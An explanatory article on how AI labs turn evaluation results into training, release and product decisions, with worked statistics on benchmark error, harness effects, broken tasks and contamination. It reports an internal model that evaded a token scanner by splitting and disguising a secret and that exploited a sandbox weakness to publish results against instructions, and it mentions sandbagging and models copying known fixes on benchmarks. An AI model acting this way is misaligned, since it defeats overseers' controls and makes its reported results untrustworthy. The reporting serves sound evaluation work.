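# How AI labs use evaluation results to decide on training, release and products

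## What AI labs decide, and what a test result can contribute

AI labs are companies that train large artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They run evaluations on a model throughout its development. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a rule for scoring the outcome. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Others are looser, such as a simulated office in which the model has to finish a job without exceeding its permissions. Labs use the results to choose training data, choose between versions of a model, decide whether to release it, and set how the finished product behaves.

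A score alone can't settle any of these questions. Someone has to use the test result to estimate how the model will perform in use, then weigh the consequences of a mistake in either direction. So how much a result can contribute depends on the decision, and the decisions change as the model is developed.

### The making of a model

A model starts as a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, a training program feeds the network text and other data and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The lab decides which data to use and in what proportions. Trying every option at full size would cost too much, so labs compare the options on small runs, which are cheap training runs of a small model, and extrapolate from the results. They also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model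 at particular points in its training. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a benchmark may reveal little about a model this early. Perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, gives an earlier and more continuous reading.

Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps used for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses from people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers to a prompt, the lab rates them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. Some signals concern correctness, others safety or whether users like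 the answer, and the weight the lab gives each one shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model, which it has to evaluate again because changes that help individually can do harm together. The result is a candidate, a trained version of a model that the lab is considering for release. Different data and reward signals produce different candidates, and the lab has to choose among them.

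Whether to continue training at all has become a separate decision. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the most severe level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most capable models.

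Employees usually use a model before customers do, and at that point it works on real systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different checks for three settings. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). For internal use, it tests alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and monitors behaviour closely. For outside customers, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

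Labs also learn from using their models internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the existing tests had not captured. In one case, a scanner detected an access token in the model's code and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and put them back together while the program ran. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

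The decision to release a model to the public has the most formal rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. Many use release thresholds, which are levels of capability or misbehaviour at which the lab's rules require safeguards, delay or a stop. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before releasing it. "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. An advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A lab also has to choose whether to host the model on its own servers and let users send requests, or to publish the weights for anyone to download.

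Users receive a product that includes both a model and a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, time limits and memory that software supplies to the model. The lab decides what the model may do without approval, what information it keeps between conversations and what its default tone is. Tests also use a harness, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that giving a model tools such as internet access changes how it performs on an otherwise identical assessment. If a lab tests a model in one harness and sells it in another, the test results are evidence about a slightly different system from the one it sells.

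### The evidence a lab holds

By the time a candidate model is ready, a lab has several kinds of evidence about it, and each kind misses different things. Automated tests cost the least. A lab can run thousands of questions overnight and repeat them on every candidate, which makes these tests the natural choice for comparing models, but they cover only what someone thought to write a question about. OpenAI treats its automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality as a proxy for how useful a model will be.

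Automated tests measure either capability or behaviour, and the two kinds of result need to be interpreted differently. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. A low score may reflect clumsy prompting, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance, so the score is better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it reports honestly or stays within its authorisation, but the model may act differently outside the test.

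Expert hands-on testing can find faults that nobody has defined yet. Before each new model launches, OpenAI's internal experts spend a lot of time talking with it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They know the intended behaviour well and can notice that something feels wrong before they can say what it is. But there are few of these experts, they focus on what already worries them, and their impressions are hard to weigh against good test scores.

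Labs decide which safety tests can block a launch, and that choice matters as much as the quality of the tests. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (the invention of false facts), but had used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. It then committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking. Until a lab makes that change, a test may accurately detect a fault without delaying the release.

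In red-teaming, people inside or outside the lab act as attackers and search for ways to make the model fail. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that there is none, and its strength depends on whether the red team had the skill, time and tools of a real attacker. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert red-teaming as slower than automated testing but better at probing complex scenarios. It also cautions that techniques for getting more out of a model improve quickly after release, so people may be able to draw out abilities some months later that they couldn't at launch.

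An A/B test compares two versions of a model by giving each to randomly chosen users. It is the only item on OpenAI's pre-launch list that involves ordinary users with their own purposes. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures cannot reveal harms that users enjoy or fail to notice, and they are likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has less than a 10% chance of including anyone affected. OpenAI runs its safety checks first because the trial also exposes people to the model.

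Monitoring adds a record of what the model did in real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing, a deliberate search for misaligned behaviour. Monitoring avoids the artificiality of a test, but its evidence comes after the model has had a chance to do damage.

### When to ship and when to hold

A test can clear a model that has the fault it checks for (a false pass) or flag a model that doesn't (a false alarm). OpenAI's long-running model is an example of a false pass, because the tests in use at the time did not predict what it did in the company's own systems.

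There is also evidence that tests can raise false alarms. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction. A lab that assumed the models would fail as often in use as in the evaluations would have overestimated their failure rate. These results are averages, so they do not establish the false-alarm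 rate of any particular test.

How good a test has to be depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate has a serious fault, *C* the cost of shipping it with that fault, and *H* the cost of holding the model back. *C* includes harm to users and to other people, repairs and lost trust. *H* includes lost revenue and the benefits that users go without in the meantime. Shipping is the better choice when

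*p* × *C* < *H*, which is the same as *p* < *H* / *C*.

If shipping the fault would cost 20 times as much as holding the model, the cut-off is one in twenty, or 5%.

Suppose now that experience with earlier models puts the chance of a fault at 10% before testing. The test catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such candidates, 100 have the fault, and the test flags 80 of them and passes 20. Of the 900 sound candidates it flags 45 and passes 855. Altogether 875 candidates pass and 20 of those are faulty, so after a pass the chance of a fault is about 2.3%. Among the 125 that fail, 80 are faulty, which is 64%. With *s* for the share of faults that the test catches and *f* for its rate of false alarms, the general formula for a pass is

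P(fault | pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Without the test, the lab should hold this candidate, since its 10% chance of a fault is above the cut-off. A pass lowers that chance to 2.3%, which is low enough to ship. If the test catches only half of the faults, however, 50 of the 905 models that pass are faulty, or 5.5%, and the lab should still hold. It should also hold after a fail, so the weaker test can't change the decision. With these numbers, a test has to catch more than 55% of faults before a pass can change the decision.

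The starting probability of a fault matters just as much. If it is 30% instead of 10%, a pass on the better test leaves an 8.3% chance of a fault, and the lab should hold. A lab that has just changed its training method or given a model new powers is in this position, because the record of earlier models is a poor guide to the new one.

A second test helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first test's. If it has the same error rates but misses different faults, passing both tests lowers the chance that the model has a fault from 10% to about 0.5%. If it misses the same faults, the chance stays at 2.3%, where the first pass left it, however many such tests the model passes. Before the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model markedly flattering, the automated tests and the A/B test both gave good results, but neither adequately measured flattery.

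A fail also doesn't prove that a model is faulty. In the example, 64% of the flagged candidates are faulty and the rest are sound, so it may be sensible to run a slower, more thorough test before retraining the model. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may deliberately send too many models on to further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing.

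Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but a lab can estimate the share of faults that a check catches by trying it on known failures. OpenAI did something similar with the new safeguards for its long-running model, replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. But the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay, and the replays could not show whether the safeguards would catch kinds of failure that had yet to occur.

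The possible losses are even harder to weigh, partly because the lab bears much of the loss from waiting, while users and bystanders bear much of the harm from a fault. A lab that counts only its own losses will set the cut-off too high. For the most severe harms, safety policies largely remove this judgment from whoever wants to launch. A rule that a model with a given capability stays unreleased until safeguards are in place amounts to deciding beforehand that no ordinary loss from delay could justify the risk.

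### What the lab can take back

A fault does more harm the more people are exposed to it and the longer the lab takes to undo the release. A hosted model runs on machines that the lab controls, so the lab can replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI took around 24 hours to fully roll back the flattering GPT-4o update. If a lab has published a model's weights, it can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and a fault in those copies may stay in use for years.

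Publishing a model's weights also weakens the safeguards that a lab has trained into it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even people with few resources can reach abilities that safety training masks, either through jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) or through basic fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights can attempt the fine-tuning out of the lab's sight, so the relevant test is one run on the model with its safeguards removed.

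In the worked example, suppose that publishing the weights makes a fault 100 times as bad as holding the release, rather than 20 times. The cut-off falls to 1%. The better test, which leaves a 2.3% chance of a fault after a pass, no longer justifies release. A test with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch more than 91% of faults to do so. Suppose instead that the lab hosts the model, admits a small group of users and can withdraw it within hours, so that a fault is only five times as bad as holding. The cut-off rises to 20%. The lab could release the model at the original 10% chance of a fault with no test at all, and would have reason to stop only if the model failed one. The ratios are invented, but they show why the same result can justify a limited trial and fall well short of justifying publication. A lab can also do part of its testing in use when it can reverse the release,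 but it has to test beforehand when it can't.

Rollback only limits harm from faults that the lab notices, so how well it works depends on the lab's monitoring. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. For example, OpenAI's long-running model was attempting a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its method to the contest's public page. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it.

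## Telling a real difference between two scores from chance

Many of a lab's decisions depend on comparing scores. Suppose the current model solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks and a candidate solves 77%. The candidate may be worse, or its score may be lower by chance, because of which tasks were selected or random variation in that run. A lab can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap this large, and how many tasks it would need to detect a real difference of that size.

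### The error in a single score

A benchmark holds only some of the tasks its designers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, so that the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is

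SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, either way, so the score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

The interval is an approximation that fails on small tests. If a model passes 20 tasks out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model that fails 14% of such tasks would still pass 20 in a row about one time in twenty. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such intervals are usually far too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks, and warns against using them with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

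### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models take different sets of tasks, the errors of both scores contribute to the error of the difference:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

If the current model scores 80% and the candidate scores 77%, on 500 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 8.1 points to a gain of 2.1, so the lab can't tell whether the candidate is worse.

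Usually, though, both models take the same tasks. Tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and much of the luck in the selection cancels out. Suppose both models solve 368 of the 500 tasks and both fail 83. The current model alone solves 32, and the candidate alone solves 17. The scores are still 80% and 77%, but the models disagree on only 49 tasks, or about 10%. With *d* for the share of tasks on which they disagree and *δ* for the difference in scores, the paired standard error is

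SE(paired) = √((*d* − *δ*²) / *n*).

This gives 1.4 points, and the interval now runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a fall of 5.7, so the same two scores narrowly support the conclusion that the candidate is worse.

Pairing helps more when the two models disagree on fewer tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many evaluations the paired error is about as large as the error of a single score. If both models score about 80%, that means they disagree on about 16% of tasks. More closely related models, such as two versions of one model, might disagree on about 10%. The rate can't fall much lower for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools, because an agent often gets different results when it repeats the same task. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran an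 unchanged agent on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix, and 6 to 8% of the outcomes changed.

A paired comparison requires each model's result on each task, not just its total score. It can use only the tasks that both models attempted, which isn't always the full benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks on o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems.

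### Related tasks and repeated runs

These formulas treat tasks as independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related ones. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, contains each of its problems in ten languages. A model that misunderstands the passage or the problem may get the whole group wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of different tasks *i* and *j* in the same group:

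SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where *sᵢ* is the score on task *i*, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group at once, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that it grew by a factor of 1.1 on one reading benchmark and 3 on another. On MGSM the factor was 1.9, which means that 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. For a comparison of two models, the same correction applies to the differences in their scores.

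Some of the error arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several runs of every task reduces this error, but not the error from the choice of tasks. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, two runs per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one run, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Results from repeated runs of the same task are also correlated, so five runs of 100 tasks give less information than one run of 500 tasks.

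An agent's score can vary by several points between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each combination was run ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where a model should in theory repeat itself exactly, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still differ between runs. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens (fragments of text) were identical. The model then searched a single file in one attempt and a whole directory in the other, and only the attempt that searched the directory fixed the bug.

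The standard deviation between runs, meaning their scores' typical distance from the average, was about 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that with this much variation, a lab needs about 9 runs of each agent to reliably detect a 2-point difference, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

Those figures apply only to differences on these 500 tasks. As Wang points out, the spread between reruns doesn't show how the scores would change with other tasks, and some published error bars measure only that spread. The top entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, which ranks agents on about 90 command-line tasks with five runs of each, scores 83.8% with a margin of 1.2 points. Even if all the roughly 450 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 1.7 points, so the published margin is too narrow to account for the choice of tasks.

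Repeated runs also show where an agent is unreliable. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one model on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so an overall score can stay stable even when results on many individual cases change between runs.

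### Allowing for many comparisons

Labs usually call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With many comparisons, some will pass this test by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated comparisons among four equally good models, which make six pairs, and found a significant difference in at least one pair 19% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, and it lowered that rate to about 4%.

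Mandujano Reyes also compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction. A lab that tries many versions and keeps the highest scorer has a related problem, because the highest score is probably due partly to luck.

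### How many tasks a comparison needs

A lab can work out beforehand whether an evaluation is large enough. It chooses the smallest difference it cares about and the power it wants, which is the probability of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. Miller's formula for the number of tasks can be written as

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *V* / *δ*²,

where *V* is the variance of the difference in score on a single task. For a 5% significance level *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power *z*₂ is 0.84, so the squared sum is 7.85.

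For a fall from 80% to 77%, *δ* is 0.03. If the models take different tasks, *V* is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.337, and each model needs about 2,900 tasks. If they take the same tasks and disagree on 10% of them, *V* is 0.10 − 0.03², or 0.099, and about 860 tasks are enough. The table also shows two less favourable cases and the smallest fall from 80% that 500 tasks could detect with the same power.

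| Comparison | Tasks per model to detect a 3-point fall | Smallest fall detectable with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | 2,900 | 7.5 points |
| Same tasks, 16% disagreement | 1,400 | 5.0 points |
| Same tasks, 10% disagreement | 860 | 3.9 points |
| Same tasks, 10% disagreement, corrected for six comparisons | 1,300 | 4.9 points |

Many agent benchmarks are too small to reliably tell a real difference between two scores from chance. If two models attempt the same 500 tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, a lab would miss a real 3-point fall more than 40% of the time. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, Liu and Han estimated that a single pair of runs would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

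### Variation from the test set-up

The calculations so far assume that both models took the test under the same conditions. For an agent, those conditions include the computer it works on. Anthropic's 2026 article *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with the same harness at six levels of computing resources, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's specifications to no cap.

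Under strict enforcement, the system stopped any task that exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. With three times the specified resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely reduced errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4. Agents could now install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests. Overall, the score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

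Memory limits can favour one model over another. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many standard tools and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Staff also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they did not measure this. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

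Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so it mainly reflected a difference in speed. Delayed model responses and shared download bandwidth also use up the time allowed, according to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), which reports that lifting the time and memory limits raised scores by 5 to 10 points.

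In 2025, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed a company's score from the leaderboard because the company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks had a five-minute limit. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never use up. The maintainers now require new runs whenever the resources change.

The evidence on harnesses is more mixed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8% in another. To test whether such gaps exceed the variation between identical runs, Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. No harness was consistently best. *Harbor Adapters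 and Harbor-Index* (2026) likewise found that scores ranged 5.2 times as widely across models as across harnesses.

These averages hide large effects in particular combinations of model and harness. One model in Liu and Han's study did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode did not resume answers that had reached the length limit. Another model did 14 points better in OpenCode than in one of the other two. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the harness explained just 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, yet one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the others. A lab that sells its model in a single harness needs to know how the model performs in that harness, which an average over other models won't show.

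Repeating a test in the same set-up doesn't average these effects away, because every run shares them. The lab has to give both models the same machines, limits and harness, and preferably spread the runs over several days. It can also compare two samples from the same model, in which case any difference the test reports must be false. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes such a null test and cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Error bars don't account for faulty tasks either, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken.

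### When the difference is too small to resolve

The most direct response to an unclear result is to add tasks, but good tasks are expensive to write, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks. Running each task more times can partly make up for having too few. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

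A lab may get more information from the same tasks by using a finer metric. If a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, the lab can record the probability the model gave to the right answer instead of marking one answer right or wrong. This removes the random variation between answers. The method doesn't work when the model has to reason at length or act as an agent.

Agents can also receive a continuous score, but their work may vary too much from run to run for this to help. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and measured its accuracy on a million flights the agents had not seen. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' average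 scores. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

In the same experiment, however, making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the best of the rest reliably produced a better program. A team that needs one good program can therefore get it this way without knowing which agent is better on average.

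When two scores are too close to tell apart, a lab can also decide on other grounds, such as price. The first two entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard are 0.7 points apart, well within their margins of error, but one run cost $2,059, nearly four times as much as the other, at $553.

Before treating two models as equivalent, a lab should set the largest fall in score it would accept and check whether the data rule out a bigger one. Suppose a candidate scores 79% and the current model 80% on the same 500 tasks, with exactly one of them correct on 10% of the tasks. The difference is not significant, but the 90% confidence interval includes a fall of up to 3.3 points. That is enough evidence to go ahead if the lab can accept a fall of 4 points, but not if it can accept only 2. Like the cut-off for shipping, the limit should depend on the stakes and on how easily the lab could reverse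 the release.

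## Checking that a test measures what the decision needs

A gap between two scores can be far too large to be due to chance and still be weak evidence about the models. The tests may reject correct work, the models may have seen the answers, the budget may have run out too early, or the tasks may be so easy that every candidate passes. More runs won't fix these problems, so someone has to examine the tasks, the grading and the transcripts of what the model did. OpenAI did this for two coding benchmarks in 2026 and then withdrew its support for both.

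### Broken tasks and graders

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, builds its tasks from bugs that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. The original developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular fix, so a test can require details that aren't in the report.

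In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 of the problems became SWE-bench Verified, whose scores became standard in model announcements. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the cause was the models or the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. The company chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem, for example, asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type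 hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The problem description never gives that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked functionality that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the developers had fixed three bugs together, and the tests check all three.

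The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a model had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that. OpenAI's audit also didn't examine the problems that models appear to solve, which have most of the tests lenient enough to pass a wrong solution.

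GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the task description doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three labs about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification code. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

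### The replacement benchmark

The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, warned against the switch. An audit of 100 random tasks had found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task asks for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task requires a wrong answer because the project once had a bug that made its "is not one of" rule behave like "is one of", and the benchmark kept the tests from before the fix.

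The leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents explored each task's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task, and they found 249, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true number could be higher. OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026 without naming a successor, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

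Most of the faults lower scores, because they can fail a correct solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description calls for one space and the hidden test expects two. Lenient tests raise scores. The engineers considered leniency the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. That leaves roughly a quarter of all tasks with faults that can fail a correct solution. A model that failed all of those would score at most 75 to 77%, yet the top-scoring model reached 80.3%. It must have passed some of them by guessing what the tests required, remembering the original fix or looking it up.

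Faults of this kind are common in other benchmarks too. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some tasks had too little time or memory for a valid solution, and others had instructions that didn't match the tests. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists nine tasks that depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the order of the 19 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means the two orders are identical). A claim about the share of tasks an agent can complete would therefore have been badly wrong, but most choices between agents would have been the same.

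To find broken tasks, a lab can start with those its best model keeps failing and read their tests alongside the instructions. It also needs to read a sample of passing attempts, or it will miss tests that are too lenient. OpenAI notes that AI agents have made this checking much cheaper. After a task is repaired, old and new scores may no longer be comparable. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether they are. A change in the first number means labs must run their models again, a change in the second means they need only regrade saved work, and a change in the third means old scores still stand.

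### How answers reach a model

Contamination usually means that a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any way a model can get information about the answer without using the ability the test is supposed to measure. It distinguishes five types based on the remedy each one needs.

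| Type | How the answer reaches the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contain the test's questions | Keep the test private |
| Derivative | The training data contain the documents behind the questions, such as published case reports behind a medical test | Trace the sources, or ask questions that combine several |
| Temporal | The training data contain the outcome that the model is supposed to predict | Ask about outcomes that are still unknown |
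| Distributional | The questions are new but follow a familiar pattern | Change names, numbers and details, and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Seal off the sources and read the transcripts |

Keeping a test private prevents only the direct type. Unlike the others, the acquired type depends on the particular run, so a benchmark's designers can't rule it out for everyone who uses it.

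According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, agents taking the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro could look up the correct fix, because the files they were given included the project's full history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of its successful solutions came from finding the known fix, usually on the public web. When Cursor removed the project histories and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

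Copying raised Opus 4.8's score by much less than the number of copied answers would suggest. If 63% of its successes were copies, they accounted for about 55 points of its score, but sealing off the answers lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could evidently solve most of those tasks without copying.

### Inflated scores and intact rankings

Memorised answers add to a score only where the model would otherwise have failed. If a model can solve a share *a* of the questions and has memorised the answers to a random share *m*, its score is

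score = *a* + *m*(1 − *a*).

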